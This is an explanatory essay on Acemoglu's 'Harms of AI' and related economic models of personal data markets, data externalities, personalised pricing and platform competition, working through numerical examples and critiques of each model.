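# Acemoglu's "Harms of AI" on personal data, privacy and market competition

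## What the essay claims about data

*Harms of AI* is an essay by Daron Acemoglu about the economic, social and political damage that artificial intelligence could do in an unregulated market. Acemoglu is an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and a winner of the 2024 Nobel prize in economics. He wrote the essay for the *Oxford Handbook of AI Governance* and released it as a working paper in 2021. The handbook version came out in July 2023.

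Between those two dates OpenAI released ChatGPT, and most people's idea of AI changed. The essay reflects the earlier idea. Acemoglu mostly uses "AI" to mean prediction. To decide which advertisement to show or what price to charge, for example, a company predicts what a customer will probably do by running machine learning (software that finds patterns in examples) over a very large data set. In slides from October 2021, also titled *Harms of AI*, Acemoglu (2021) describes such systems as learning "narrow tasks". He did not have conversational assistants in mind, though a note to the 2023 text mentions large language models, the technology behind them.

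Acemoglu begins the essay with data, and his argument about it does not depend on his other arguments. He also argues that employers may use AI to automate and monitor work in ways that hold down wages without raising productivity much, and that social media algorithms, government surveillance and automation itself may weaken democracy.

### Three claims

Acemoglu argues that platforms, meaning companies whose online services collect data from their users, will gather more personal data than is good for society, in the sense that the people described by the data lose more than anybody gains from its use. Some of these losses are financial. If a man would pay up to $40 for a haircut and the barber charges $25, the $15 difference is the man's consumer surplus. A barber who knew his limit could charge $40 and eliminate that surplus. Economists call this price discrimination, or personalised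 pricing when the seller sets each price from data about the individual customer. Acemoglu also counts losses unrelated to prices, since people may value privacy because they want to avoid targeted advertising, keep some independence of mind, hide a habit from acquaintances or escape political persecution.

Acemoglu argues that data can harm competition when one firm knows its customers much better than its rival does. That firm can tailor its product to each customer, which benefits them, but it can also set each price close to the most the customer would pay. Acemoglu adds an indirect effect. The well-informed firm concentrates on the customers it knows and stops competing for the others, so the rival can raise its prices too, even though it holds no special data about its customers. He calls this "unfair competition" and models it formally in the essay's appendix.

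In Acemoglu's model of unfair competition, total surplus (the combined gains of users and firms) rises because products fit people better, but consumers as a group lose. His objection there is to how the gains are divided. A higher price can shift gains from customers to firms without changing the total. Suppose a customer would pay up to $40 for a haircut that costs the barber $15 in time and rent. At a price of $25, the customer gains $15 and the barber $10. At $40, the barber gains all $25.

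In his account of manipulation, Acemoglu supposes that a platform can predict a customer's weaknesses better than the customer can, and uses this to sell products that are tempting now but leave the customer worse off later. Total surplus can fall because people end up with worse products. His examples, which he calls anecdotal, include the American chain store Target, which forecast which women were pregnant and sent them disguised advertisements for baby products, and companies that estimate "prime vulnerability moments" for impulse purchases. Sellers have always done something similar, and the legal scholars Jon Hanson and Douglas Kysar argued in 1999 that if people err in predictable ways, somebody will profit from the errors. The usual view is that shoppers learn to recognise the tricks, but Acemoglu argues that prediction has improved so suddenly that what they learned about the old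 tricks no longer protects them.

That last claim depends on consumers misjudging their own situation. The claim about privacy is more awkward for economists because Acemoglu says that a market in personal data can go wrong even when every user is perfectly rational and free to refuse.

### The view he opposes

Economists had a plausible, long-standing answer to worries about privacy, which Acquisti (2024), in *The Economics of Privacy at a Crossroads*, traces to Chicago in the late 1970s. Richard Posner, who applied economics to law, treated privacy as the concealment of information, mostly unflattering information. In his view, if a lazy job applicant hides the laziness, the employer hires the wrong person and the labour market works less well. Posner also saw no good reason to doubt that people give their own privacy the weight it deserves, which he thought would often be slight. The economist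 George Stigler was similarly sceptical of privacy. Jack Hirshleifer objected in 1980 that privacy was about autonomy within society and that his colleagues had mistaken a part of the subject for the whole.

In the 1990s economists became more sympathetic to privacy. Hal Varian pointed out that a shopper may sensibly want a merchant to know her tastes but not the most she would pay. Kenneth Laudon proposed markets in which individuals could trade rights over their own data. Much of this work drew on Ronald Coase's idea that two parties who can bargain freely will reach the efficient outcome whichever of them holds the legal right at the start. As the American Economic Association explains in an article on this research, a consumer with the right to her data would charge companies for whatever she was willing to divulge. They would make a deal if the data was worth more to the company than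 secrecy was to her.

A more recent version starts from the fact that any number of firms can use the same data at once. Jones and Tonetti (2020), in *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data*, conclude from this that society may gain from wide sharing, even after allowing for privacy. Their summary for general readers, *Consumers should own their data*, gives the example of software that reads medical scans, which will do worse if trained on one hospital's patients than on every patient in the country. Firms that own data use everything they have on their own customers, giving no weight to privacy, and share too little with competitors who might displace them. Consumers who owned the data would consider their own privacy and would also have a reason to sell to several buyers. A Tesla driver, for example, might sell driving records to both Tesla and Waymo. In Jones and Tonetti's simulations,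 consumer ownership often comes very close to the best possible outcome.

Jones and Tonetti do not trust companies to respect privacy, but they think that giving people property rights over their data largely solves the problem. Acemoglu cites their work as an example of the standard view, and he disputes whether ownership can solve it.

The standard view also rests on how people behave. Economists generally prefer to infer what people want from what they do, a method they call revealed preference, and people hand over their data for a free service or a small reward. As evidence, Acemoglu cites an experiment on students' privacy choices by Susan Athey, Christian Catalini and Catherine Tucker. Acquisti spells out the inference that, if people decide rationally, widespread disclosure shows they don't care much about privacy, so governments have little reason to step in. People tell interviewers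 that they do care, but economists of this school give more weight to the behaviour.

Together, the two arguments leave little basis for criticism, because either people receive fair payment for their data or the loss is so small that the payment hardly matters.

### Data about one person describes other people

Acemoglu answers that both arguments treat a person's data as if it concerned only that person, which it almost never does. Companies collect records for AI to learn from some cases and apply what they learn to similar ones, so a person who shares her data also informs the company about people like her.

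This makes data a case of what economists call an externality, an effect of someone's decision on people who had no part in it. A man who burns leaves in his garden imposes one if the smoke dirties his neighbour's washing. He considers the trouble of carting the leaves away but not the damage to the washing. A data externality is the effect on other people when one person's data reveals something about them. The effect can be good, as when the medical scans help strangers get better diagnoses, or bad, as when the strangers would have preferred to remain unknown.

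Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2021), in slides titled *Too Much Data*, describe two ways in which some people's data can reveal information about others. The information can be direct, as when a Facebook post mentions friends or an app collects the details of its users' contacts. Their extreme case is the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica, which obtained useful information about some 50 million Facebook users from the 270,000 who had downloaded a quiz app. The information can also be predictive. If a company knows the favourite restaurants, bars and television programmes of people of a certain age, sex, education and occupation in one district, it can make a good guess about anyone else like them. A rule could forbid apps to copy their users' address books, but it is much harder to see whose consent a company should need for the restaurant guess, since nobody has mentioned the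 person it is about.

If people have property rights over their data, a woman who sells hers will ask for enough to cover her own loss of privacy, but she has no reason to ask for enough to cover the losses of people who resemble her. Coase's bargain fails because most of the affected people never take part in it. Owning their own data wouldn't help them, because the company is learning about them from hers.

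The low price of data is a misleading measure of how much people value their privacy. Someone whose friends have all uploaded their address books to a service gains very little by withholding her own phone number from it. She may as well give it up for a small convenience, even if she would have much preferred to keep it private. Her friends are in the same position with respect to her, so everyone accepts a low price because everyone else is selling. Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2022) model such a market formally in *Too Much Data* and show how far the price can fall.

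I think this reply shows that a low price for data does not prove that people place little value on privacy, but it gives weaker support to the claim that companies collect too much. People who truly did not mind being known would also sell their data cheaply, so the low price fits both explanations. Choosing between them requires another way to measure what privacy is worth, and evidence of how much companies learn about people who do not share their data.

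Acquisti makes a criticism of the standard view that Acemoglu does not. He objects that economists still largely think of privacy as withholding information, while psychologists and philosophers think of it as control over what one shares and with whom. His example is HIV patients who refused to let clinics trace them through electronic records. Acquisti thinks these patients had too little privacy, though an economist may see the cost of too much. He argues that they would have been more willing to share their records if they could have trusted the clinic to use them only for treatment. Acemoglu lists a broad range of reasons for wanting privacy, but his formal work still treats a person's privacy as a matter of how well a company can predict her.

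### How sure he is, and what he would do

Acemoglu says at the outset, and again in the conclusion, that his arguments are theoretical and that there is not enough evidence to test them. On whether data externalities matter in practice, he writes that "we do not know for sure". If data is as valuable as people in the industry believe, its benefits will outweigh these harms, although platforms will still pay users too little. He offers two plausible reasons, but no measurements, to suspect that privacy matters all the same. Companies such as Google, Meta and Amazon have enough market power to take a good deal from consumers, and privacy is becoming more important to people who organise dissent.

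Acemoglu is less careful in a column for the economics site VoxEU, where he writes that current AI technologies are more likely to bring adverse social consequences than the promised gains. The handbook chapter supports only the weaker claims that the harms are possible, that he believes several of them are real, and that someone should investigate them.

Acemoglu wants regulation of how companies collect and use data. To protect privacy, he suggests removing the part of a person's data that reveals information about other people, and warns that simply making records anonymous would not do this. He also suggests direct limits on how platforms may use what they know. He mentions price controls and limits on price discrimination as remedies for unfair competition, but admits that these are far from straightforward. To counter manipulation, he would try prominent, specific warnings, which might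 work for some consumers.

Acemoglu doubts that breaking up the large platforms or helping new ones enter would be enough to prevent the harms he describes. A second platform competing for users may make the data externality worse, and two companies facing the same gullible customers may both exploit them. His 2021 slides list reliance on competition among the "non-starters", but the chapter is more qualified. There he accepts that if each firm could get data on the other's customers, and if the authorities could prevent collusion, the firms might compete fiercely and consumers would do better.

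Acemoglu does not expect new inventions to correct the problem either. Companies can pay far more for tools that exploit data than consumers can pay for tools that protect it, so researchers will tend to build what the companies want. He therefore wants governments to redirect research as well as regulate its use, but he cautions that many rulers in history have blocked new technology and ruined their economies.

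Acemoglu's broadest proposal is a "precautionary regulatory principle", under which governments should slow the use of AI in advance in areas where the damage would be politically and socially hard to undo after wide adoption. He applies it chiefly to political discourse. If AI weakens democratic debate, it also weakens voters' ability to later rein in the companies that profit. The VoxEU column extends the principle to automation and the monitoring of workers, and in the 2023 chapter he gives it as his reason for signing that year's open letter calling for a six-month halt to the training of large language models. He does not name consumer data among the candidates, although what a company has learned about a person is hard to erase.

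## Models of the data market: why privacy sells too cheaply

The model in *Too Much Data* has one platform and n users. Each user has a type, a number that represents what the platform wants to know about her, such as the most she would pay for a product. The platform cannot see anyone's type, but it knows how much types vary and how closely any two users' types are correlated. Acemoglu and colleagues assume that types follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), mostly to keep the algebra manageable.

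Each user also owns some personal data, which equals her type plus random noise with a variance of 1. For example, her purchase history is a good but imperfect guide to her tastes. If she sells this data, the platform can make a better guess about her and about anyone whose type is correlated with hers. The leaked information about a user is the resulting fall in the platform's average squared error about her. If types have a variance of 1, that error is 1 without any data and 1/2 with her data alone, so the leaked information about her is 1/2.

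The platform gains 1 for every unit of information leaked about any user. Each user loses v for every unit leaked about her, where v is the value she places on privacy and can differ between users. The platform makes each user a take-it-or-leave-it price offer for her data, and all users decide at the same time. A user who refuses is paid nothing, but she still loses v for every unit of information that other users' data reveals about her.

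### How the price falls

A platform that makes take-it-or-leave-it offers pays each user the least she will accept. In deciding what to accept, she ignores any loss she would suffer whether or not she sells. The price is therefore v times the extra leakage that her own data causes (Theorem 2 in the paper).

If two users' types have correlation r and only the second user sells, the platform's error about the first falls by r²/2, to 1 − r²/2. A user's own data reduces a remaining error of e by e²/(1 + e). With e = 1 − r²/2, the extra leakage from the first user's data is (2 − r²)²/(2(4 − r²)), and the price is v times this amount.

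| Correlation r | Leaked by the other user's data | Added by her own data (price when v = 1) | Total leaked about her |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.408 | 0.533 |
| 0.9 | 0.405 | 0.222 | 0.627 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.167 | 0.667 |

As the correlation r between the two users rises from 0 to 1, the price of each user's data falls from v/2 to v/6, even though the platform learns more about her. The price falls because a person's own data adds less to what the platform knows about her when others have shared more, a property called submodularity. Once r passes about 0.85, the platform pays less in total for both users' data than it would pay for one user's alone. At r = 0.9, it pays 0.44v for both, compared with 0.5v for one.

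Acemoglu and colleagues open their paper with a more dramatic example, in which two nearly identical users sell their data for almost nothing. In their formal model, however, two users never receive less than v/6 each. A price near zero requires either data without noise, in which case the extra leakage is 1 − r², or a large number of users. If n users all have the same type, the platform's error is 1/n with data from n − 1 of them and 1/(n + 1) with data from all n. Each user's price is v times the difference, or v/(n(n + 1)). A hundred such users would get v/10,100 each. The platform would pay v/101 in total, about a fiftieth of what one of them could charge if she were the only user.

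All this assumes that users have something to lose, which the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, denies. In ITIF's *Big Tech’s Free Online Services Aren’t Costing Consumers Their Privacy* (2023), Hadi Houalla starts from the same fact as Jones and Tonetti, that sharing data does not use it up, and concludes that a user who tells a platform she likes soccer is no worse off. But v measures the harm to a user of being known, which doesn't depend on how much data she has left. The man in the barber's chair still knows his own limit after the barber learns it, but he now pays $15 more for his haircut.

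Houalla's better argument is that routine data collection rarely hurts anyone, because the platform's computers choose the audience for an advertisement and the advertiser never learns who saw it. In the model, this means v is close to zero. Acemoglu and colleagues cannot refute that, since they assume values for v and work out the consequences. Houalla also cites the search engine DuckDuckGo, which does not track its users and had 0.8% of the market in 2023, as a sign that people care little about privacy. That is weaker evidence, because a person gains less by leaving Google if Google can still predict her behavior from the data of people who stay.

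### When the market does harm

A low price for data does not by itself make society worse off. If every user has v below 1, the platform gains more from the information than the users lose, and the data externality only moves money from users to the platform. Without correlations between users' data, the market would also produce the right outcome for people with v above 1, because they would ask for more than their data was worth to the platform and keep it.

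The market can be inefficient, meaning that it fails to maximise total surplus, when someone with v above 1 is correlated with another user. Acemoglu and colleagues prove (Theorem 3) that it is inefficient if the other user's v is below 1 and the person with v above 1 values privacy highly enough. If the people with v above 1 are correlated only with one another, the market is inefficient when their v is moderately above 1. At higher values, the platform cannot afford their data.

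Suppose the first user has v = 0.5, the second has v = 5, and r = 0.9. The platform buys the first user's data for 0.25. It gains 0.50 from what it learns about her and 0.41 from what it learns about the second user, for a profit of 0.66 after paying her. The second user refuses to sell but still loses 2.03. Total surplus is −1.37, so the users and the platform would together be better off with no market. The result doesn't depend on what the users expect of each other, since the first user would accept 0.25 whatever the second did.

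The result is less robust when the two users are identical. If both have v = 2 and r is again 0.9, the platform can offer each user 0.44, paying 0.89 in all for information worth 1.25. Each accepts because she expects the other to sell, and even after payment the two are together 1.62 worse off than if neither had sold. At the same prices, though, each would refuse if she expected the other to refuse. Acemoglu and colleagues assume that the platform gets whichever of these outcomes it prefers. Without that assumption, it would have to pay one user 1.00, enough to persuade her even if she sold alone, and the other 0.44, for a total of 1.44, which is more than the information is worth.

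With two users, that assumption is needed only when v is between 1.81 and 2.82. Below 1 + r², which is 1.81 here, buying one user's data is profitable whatever anyone expects, because it also informs the platform about the other user. Above 2.82, the platform cannot make a profit even with favourable expectations. The assumption hardly matters in a large group of similar people. If n users share the same type, one person's data costs v/2 and yields information worth n/2, so the platform will buy it whenever n is greater than v.

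Bergemann, Bonatti and Gan (2021), in *The Economics of Social Data*, find a similar result in a different model, where a company buys data from consumers and sells it to a producer who sets prices. The company can ensure that every consumer sells by approaching them one at a time and making each offer conditional on acceptance of the earlier ones. This costs more than relying on consumers' expectations, but the total cost grows at most logarithmically with the number of consumers, while the company's revenue grows in proportion to that number.

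Closing the market altogether raises total surplus if the data of users with v below 1 harms the other users more than society gains from information about those with v below 1. Acemoglu and colleagues illustrate this with two communities of ten people. Members of the first have v = 0.9, and correlations within each community are 0.05. If the correlation between communities is 0.1, total surplus becomes negative once v in the second community passes about 2.2. Weak correlations can therefore be enough to make closing the market an improvement, but in this example the first community's data is hardly worth collecting, with a net gain of 0.1 per unit. If its members did not mind being known at all (v = 0), the threshold would be about 13.

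In *Harms of AI*, Acemoglu allows for wider benefits, such as better products built from everyone's data, which can make data collection worthwhile where it otherwise would not be. If η is the direct gain from a unit of information about a person and γ is the gain it brings to each of the other n − 1 users, data does net good when η + γ(n − 1) is greater than v. With η = 1 and γ = 0, this is the earlier rule that v must be below 1. Among a million users, however, a γ of one hundred-thousandth adds about 10 to the total, which would justify collecting data from people who value their privacy at ten times what the platform gains. The medical scans in Jones and Tonetti's example might well have a γ of that size. A γ that large is less plausible for data that helps a company time its advertisements, but the model can't distinguish the two cases without measurements of γ.

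### Taxes, intermediaries and privacy guarantees

The standard remedy for an externality is a tax. Taxing each person's data sales at a separate rate could produce the best possible outcome, by stopping the sales that expose others too much and leaving the rest alone. Acemoglu and colleagues dismiss this as impractical because the tax authority would need to know how much each person values privacy and how strongly each person's data is correlated with everyone else's. A uniform tax requires less information. If the market as a whole does harm, a uniform tax high enough to close it is an improvement. Otherwise, the tax is not guaranteed to help, because it also prevents sales that benefit society.

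They prefer a trusted intermediary that collects everyone's data and removes the correlations before passing it on. With two users, the intermediary would subtract r times the second user's data from the first user's. What remains is uncorrelated with the second user's type, so the platform learns nothing about her unless she agrees to sell too. People who refuse to sell no longer lose anything, and total surplus cannot be negative.

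Acemoglu and colleagues state that the platform still learns as much as before about the users who sell, and that the scheme therefore never does worse than the open market. Neither claim holds in their own two-user case. If two people are almost identical, nobody can learn about one without learning about the other. When only the first user sells, the subtraction cuts the leaked information about her from 1/2 to (1 − r²)²/2, which is 0.02 at r = 0.9. The scheme guards against serious harm, but the loss of useful information can outweigh the protection. With r = 0.3 and values of privacy of 0.5 and 1.5, total surplus is 0.23 in the open market and 0.21 with the intermediary.

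Acemoglu and colleagues acknowledge that it also has practical problems. The intermediary must hold data on everyone, and even the people who most value their privacy must trust it. As a possible alternative, they suggest letting each user decide whether a company may use other people's data to choose her advertisements and services. Consent would then come from the person the data is used on rather than the person who supplies it.

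Most existing privacy technology protects the person who supplies the data. Differential privacy, for example, adds randomness to a calculation so that taking part has almost no consequences for any one person. In *Individual property rights or collective democratic governance?*, Kasy warns that such guarantees can leave people worse off as a group. He imagines job seekers who would rather not tell employers whether they plan to have children. Under differential privacy, each can answer a survey with almost no personal risk, so they all do. The employer then learns how the answers relate to public facts about every applicant, uses those facts to predict who will become a parent, and rejects those people. If everyone had kept quiet, the employer could not have made the prediction.

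Kasy's argument fits the pricing rule above. If a user's own data causes almost no extra leakage about her, her price is close to zero however much she values her privacy, and the platform can buy from everyone. Kasy compares the guarantee of differential privacy to a subsidy for carbon emissions that is meant to compensate people for climate change. Differential privacy is still useful because it prevents a company or a thief from picking out one person's answers, but it was not designed to stop a company from learning patterns. Kasy would let the people described by the data decide which patterns to look for, perhaps through a council chosen by lot.

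### What changes under other assumptions

Bergemann and colleagues give a commercial reason to expect data to be sold anonymously. In their model, a company sells consumer data to a producer, who uses it to set prices, and the company earns more if it removes identities first. A consumer who refuses to take part faces the same price whether or not the data is anonymous, because the producer has to guess her tastes from other people's data. A consumer who agrees loses less if the producer cannot tell which data is hers, so she accepts a smaller payment. As the number of consumers grows, each one's payment falls to zero and the total stays below a fixed limit. Individual payments do not fall to zero when identities are attached. A market can therefore anonymize data without regulation and still pay people almost nothing for it.

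The same model also allows for too little sharing. Suppose patients have unrelated needs for a therapy but all misjudge its risks in the same way. Comparing their data would reveal the shared mistake and help them all choose better. But no patient's needs can be predicted from the others' data, so the company would have to pay each patient in full and could not make a profit. Submodularity fails here because one patient's data becomes more useful once others have shared theirs. The result in *Too Much Data* holds for many kinds of statistical relationship, but it requires submodularity.

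Miklos-Thal, Goldfarb and colleagues (2023), in *Digital Hermits*, reach the opposite conclusion about prices. In their model, each user has a harmless fact and a sensitive one, such as a favourite flower and a sexual orientation. The company learns how the two are related from earlier users who shared both. As its predictions improve, sharing the favourite flower reveals more about the orientation. People who value their privacy highly respond by sharing nothing, and become the hermits of the title. Others see no point in withholding only the sensitive fact, and share both. As it learns, the company has to offer more for the harmless fact alone and more for the two together.

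The difference comes from what happens to someone who refuses to share her data. In *Too Much Data*, other people's data exposes her anyway, so she sells cheaply. In *Digital Hermits*, the company can't use the pattern it has learned until she reveals her flower, so withholding it still protects her and she can charge for revealing it. Which model applies depends on whether a person can keep the company from learning about her. Someone who avoids fitness apps may be able to keep her heart rate private, but hiding is much harder for someone whose address, age and occupation are already on file. Either way, a rule that lets people withhold sensitive facts gives little protection if companies can infer them. *Frontiers*, the journal version of *Digital Hermits* (Miklós-Thal, Goldfarb and colleagues, 2024), suggests that recent privacy policies make this mistake by regulating data instead of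 inferences.

### Unions, bans and markets

*Competitive Markets for Personal Data* (Galperti, Liu and Perego, 2024) shows that consumers can harm or help one another even if their data is uncorrelated. The paper considers a platform that stands between consumers and a merchant and wants to protect the consumers from high prices. Half of the consumers in a group would pay $1 for the merchant's product and half would pay $2. If the platform tells the merchant only that the group is evenly mixed, he earns the same by charging everyone $1 as by charging $2 and losing half of them, so the platform can steer him to the lower price. The $2 consumers then gain $1 each. The $1 consumers make this possible but gain nothing, since they pay what the product is worth to them.

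If selling their data costs the $1 consumers more than the platform will pay, they stay away. The merchant then knows that everyone left would pay $2 and charges that, so the $2 consumers leave as well. Galperti and Perego (2022), in an early draft under the same title, warned that consumers' control over their data can therefore leave society worse off than if platforms simply took it. Suppose there are 45 consumers who would pay $1 and 55 who would pay $2, that taking part costs each of them 60 cents, and that the platform values a dollar of consumer gains at 50 cents. With free choice, nobody takes part and the consumers keep $60 between them. If the platform seized all the data, it could mix 45 of each kind, which would produce gains of $45 for consumers and $22.50 for itself. The total of $67.50 is more than the original $60, but consumers as a group are $15 worse off.

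Galperti and colleagues propose a data union, a body that bargains over data on behalf of many users. It collects its members' data, decides how much to sell and shares out the proceeds, so it can pay the $1 consumers for the benefit they bring to the others. In their model, the union produces an efficient outcome whatever the platform's aims. A union would also help with the data externality in *Too Much Data*. The two users with v = 2 and r = 0.9 sold their data for 0.89 when they bargained separately. A union acting for both would count their combined loss and ask for at least 2.51, so it would make no sale, because the platform gains only 1.25.

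That result depends on strong assumptions. The union can charge the platform everything the data is worth, members cannot veto the sale of their own data, and a member whose data goes unsold loses nothing by having joined. A real union would also have to keep its cheapest sellers. The user with v = 0.5 in the earlier example gains nothing by staying unless somebody pays her, and if she leaves, the platform can use her data to learn about the remaining members. Cong and Mayer also favour a union in *Antitrust, Regulation, and User Union in the Era of Digital Platforms*, which models competing platforms, because they find that privacy rules and data markets cannot fully correct the problem.

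Others still hope for a market with better rules. The Brussels think tank Bruegel (2026) wants the European Union to set up regulated data markets, as an alternative to letting platforms take what they like or making sharing so difficult that it amounts to a ban. Dworczak, Perego and Veldkamp (2026), in *Privacy for Sale*, compare much the same three options for a shop that can sell its customers' records to an advertiser. If no law makes a promise of privacy binding, the shop will sell every record. A ban prevents this but may raise the product's price, because a shop that earns money from records has a reason to cut prices to attract more customers. In a data market, the shop can offer a private version and a cheaper version that allows data sales.

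The ranking depends on whether the buyers who are keenest on the product also mind most about their data. Suppose the least keen buyer loses $1 worth of privacy when the shop sells her records, and the shop cuts its price by $1 to keep her. A keener buyer gets the same discount, so she is worse off if she loses $2 worth of privacy and better off if she loses only 50 cents' worth. If keener buyers mind more, they tend to prefer a ban, while less keen buyers do at least as well in a data market. If keener buyers mind less, nobody does better under a ban. Dworczak and colleagues add that if richer people are willing to pay more for the product, poorer customers are the ones who tend to gain from a data market.

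This is a serious objection to closing data markets, because *Too Much Data* leaves out product prices, so the only loss from a ban in its model is the information. But in *Privacy for Sale*, a customer's record describes only that customer, so her discount never has to cover harm to people who resemble her. A discount that fully compensates everyone who accepts it could still expose the people who paid for the private version.

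## Models of competition: when more rivals help consumers

Acemoglu doubts that bringing in a second platform would remedy the power of a single one. He supports this with the pricing model in *Harms of AI*, in which two firms compete and consumers still lose almost everything once one of them has data.

### One firm with data

Two firms sell to customers whose tastes lie evenly along a line from 0 to 1. A product at distance d from a customer's taste is worth α − βd² to her. In this example, α = 10 and β = 4, so a perfect fit is worth 10. Production costs nothing. Before AI, each firm sells one standard product, located at its own end of the line, for 4, and customers buy from the nearer firm. A customer at either end gets a surplus of 6, one in the middle gets 5, and the average is 5.67. With the number of customers set to 1, the firms' combined profit is 4.

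AI then lets one firm learn the tastes of its past customers, on the half of the line from 0 to 1/2. The firm stops selling its standard product and instead sells each of them a perfectly fitting product for 10, its full value to the customer. The second firm is now the only seller to the other half of the market, so it moves its product to the middle of that half, at 3/4, and charges 9.75, the highest price at which everyone there still buys. Consumer surplus falls from 5.67 to 0.08 and profits rise from 4 to 9.88. Total surplus rises by only 0.29, so the harm to consumers is a transfer to the firms.

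Acemoglu says that the firm without data would not gain by cutting its price. But it would gain if the other firm's prices stayed at 10, because that firm's customers are paying 10 for something worth 10 and would leave for any better offer. If the firm without data cut its price from 9.75 to 9, it would attract everyone within a distance of 1/2 from its product, raising its sales from 0.5 to 0.75 and its profit from 4.88 to 6.75. At 7.75, it could take the whole market.

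The result therefore holds only if the firm with data can respond to a price cut with new personal prices. If it can, it will keep every past customer, since its product fits them better and costs nothing to make. The second firm then wins nobody by cutting its price, and 9.75 is the best it can do. Rhodes and Zhou (2024), in *Personalized Pricing and Competition*, find the same problem in a more general model. If only some firms can personalise and all firms set prices at once, no fixed set of prices is stable. They assume instead that firms without data post their prices first, because firms with a lot of data often have better pricing technology and can change prices more often. This assumption seems reasonable for a large online retailer.

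The assumption that the firm with data gives up its standard product is harder to defend. When its rival is charging 9.75, it could offer that product to the strangers in the other half of the market for just under 6, win all of them and add almost 3 to its profit of 5. Suppose it keeps selling to strangers, with both standard products at the ends of the line as before and the standard prices set first. The two firms compete for the strangers, and standard prices fall to 1.33 for the firm with data and 2.67 for its rival. Past customers could also buy from the rival at 2.67, so the firm with data can charge them only 5 on average.

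| | Before AI | One firm has data and drops its standard product | One firm has data and keeps its standard product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average price to its past customers | 4.00 | 10.00 | 5.00 |
| Price to everyone else | 4.00 | 9.75 | 1.33 or 2.67 |
| Consumer surplus | 5.67 | 0.08 | 6.11 |
| Profits | 4.00 | 9.88 | 3.61 |
| Total surplus | 9.67 | 9.96 | 9.72 |

Consumers as a group are then better off than before AI. The past customers' average surplus falls slightly, from 5.67 to 5, but the strangers' rises to 7.22. The firm with data earns 2.72, compared with 5 when it leaves the strangers alone. It would therefore like to promise to stay out of their half of the market, but better predictions don't give it a way to make that promise binding.

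### When both firms have data

If each firm in this example knew only its own past customers and ignored everyone else, both would charge 10 and consumers would gain nothing. If both firms knew everyone, each could offer any customer a perfect product, and they would bid the price down towards zero. A customer is protected when a second firm wants her business and knows enough to make her a good offer.

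Jacques-François Thisse and Xavier Vives published the best-known version of this argument in 1988. Rhodes and Zhou explain it with two firms at the ends of a line of length 1, where a customer loses 1 for each unit of distance between her taste and the product. With a single price for everyone, each firm charges 1. With personal prices, the firm a customer likes less will cut its price to its cost, zero, to win her, so the firm she prefers can charge only the difference between what the two products are worth to her. A customer a quarter of the way along the line pays 0.5. Nobody pays more than under the single price, and the average price falls from 1 to 0.5.

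The result that nobody pays more does not hold for every distribution of tastes. If tastes cluster in the middle of the line, many customers are nearly indifferent between the firms, which forces the single price down. Suppose the density of customers rises steadily from zero at the ends to twice the average in the middle. The single price is then 0.5, and the quarter of customers with the strongest preferences pay more than that when prices are personal. The average personal price is still lower, at 0.33. Rhodes and Zhou prove that consumers as a group gain from personal prices if everyone would buy at the single price and strong preferences are rarer than weak ones in a particular mathematical sense.

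The effect can reverse when some people would not buy at the single price. Suppose a man values his barber's haircut at $40 and a second barber's at $30, and each haircut costs $15 to provide. The second barber will go down to $15, which would leave the man $15 better off, so the first can charge only $25. But if the second barber's haircut is worth $12 to the man, less than it costs to provide, the first barber has no competitor for him and can charge $40. When costs are high compared with what people would pay, more customers have only one firm that can profitably serve them. Two firms competing for a customer with personal prices also pass on all of any cost increase, while firms that set one price for everyone usually absorb part of it.

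Personal pricing can harm consumers overall even when few of them are priced out. In Rhodes and Zhou's two-firm simulations, it does so once about 18%, 24% or 29% of consumers are priced out, depending on which of three common distributions describes what they would pay. Under a fourth, the exponential distribution, consumers lose if anyone is priced out. Adding firms helps because more people then find something worth buying. At one level of costs, personal pricing stops harming consumers once there are three firms under one distribution and seven under another. In Acemoglu's example, everyone buys both before and after AI, so his result has a different cause.

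Rhodes and Zhou give Acemoglu more support on data that only some firms hold. When nearly everyone buys, consumers can do worse in this case than if all firms had data or none did. In the example with clustered tastes, the price a customer pays plus her loss from an imperfect fit averages 0.83 if neither firm has data and 0.67 if both do. If only one has data and the other posts its price first, the average is 0.83 again, so the whole gain from competition disappears. The informed firm uses low personal prices to win customers who are better suited to its rival's product, and charges more to those who strongly prefer its own. Under some other distributions of tastes, consumers are worse off than if neither firm had data. When costs are high, though, the mixed case falls between the other two for consumers.

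Consumers may therefore gain if a regulator forces a firm with a lot of data to share it or to stop personalising prices. This supports Acemoglu's worry about unequal data, even if the informed firm does not abandon half of its market. However, these results do not suggest a loss as large as the fall from 5.67 to 0.08.

Personal prices also affect how many firms enter a market. In Rhodes and Zhou's model, a new firm that can personalise prices earns exactly what its product adds to total surplus, so the right number of firms enter. Firms keep entering until entry costs use up their profits, so consumers should receive the benefit. This argument can fail in a market with room for only one or a few firms.

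### Competition to collect data

These pricing models take as given who has the data. In the second part of *Too Much Data*, Acemoglu and colleagues consider two platforms that compete to acquire it. Each platform posts prices for users' data, and each user then joins one platform and decides whether to sell her data. Joining gives her a service, such as a social network, that improves as more people use it. The service is valuable enough that everyone joins a platform.

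Competition can create a loss even among people for whom data sharing is worthwhile. Suppose two users each have v = 0.9 and their types have a correlation of 0.9. The leaked information about each is 0.627 if both sell their data to the same platform and 0.5 if they use different ones. If the platforms pay the same, a user who moves to the other platform reduces her privacy loss by 0.114, so she will move if she values sharing a network with the other user at less than 0.114. Her move reduces the two users' combined privacy loss by 0.229, but the platforms lose information worth 0.254 and both users get a worse service.

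The first part of this loss is small, and it depends on the assumption that a user in the two-platform model suffers only from what her own platform learns about her. That assumption does not fit well with the rest of the paper. If the platform she left could still infer things about her from the data of people who stayed, and use that against her, she would have less reason to leave. She would also be in the same position as people in the one-platform model who refuse to sell their data and are exposed anyway.

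In Theorem 4 of the paper, users split inefficiently between platforms when being on the same network matters little and even the users with v below 1 care a fair amount about privacy. Their data may sell for more after the split, because less has leaked from other people, but total surplus is lower than with one platform. When the data of some users with v above 1 is correlated with that of users with v below 1, it may be best for everyone to use one platform and for the users whose data exposes others to withhold it. If the benefits of a shared network are only moderate, a second platform can prevent this by attracting some of those users and buying their data.

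Competition raises total surplus when the benefits of a shared network are very large. A rival platform then cannot lure away a small group of users, but everyone might leave together. That threat, which a monopolist does not face, can stop the platform they use from buying data that exposes people who value their privacy highly. However, Acemoglu and colleagues note that outcomes can still be inefficient in this case, and it is hard to see how millions of users would coordinate a move.

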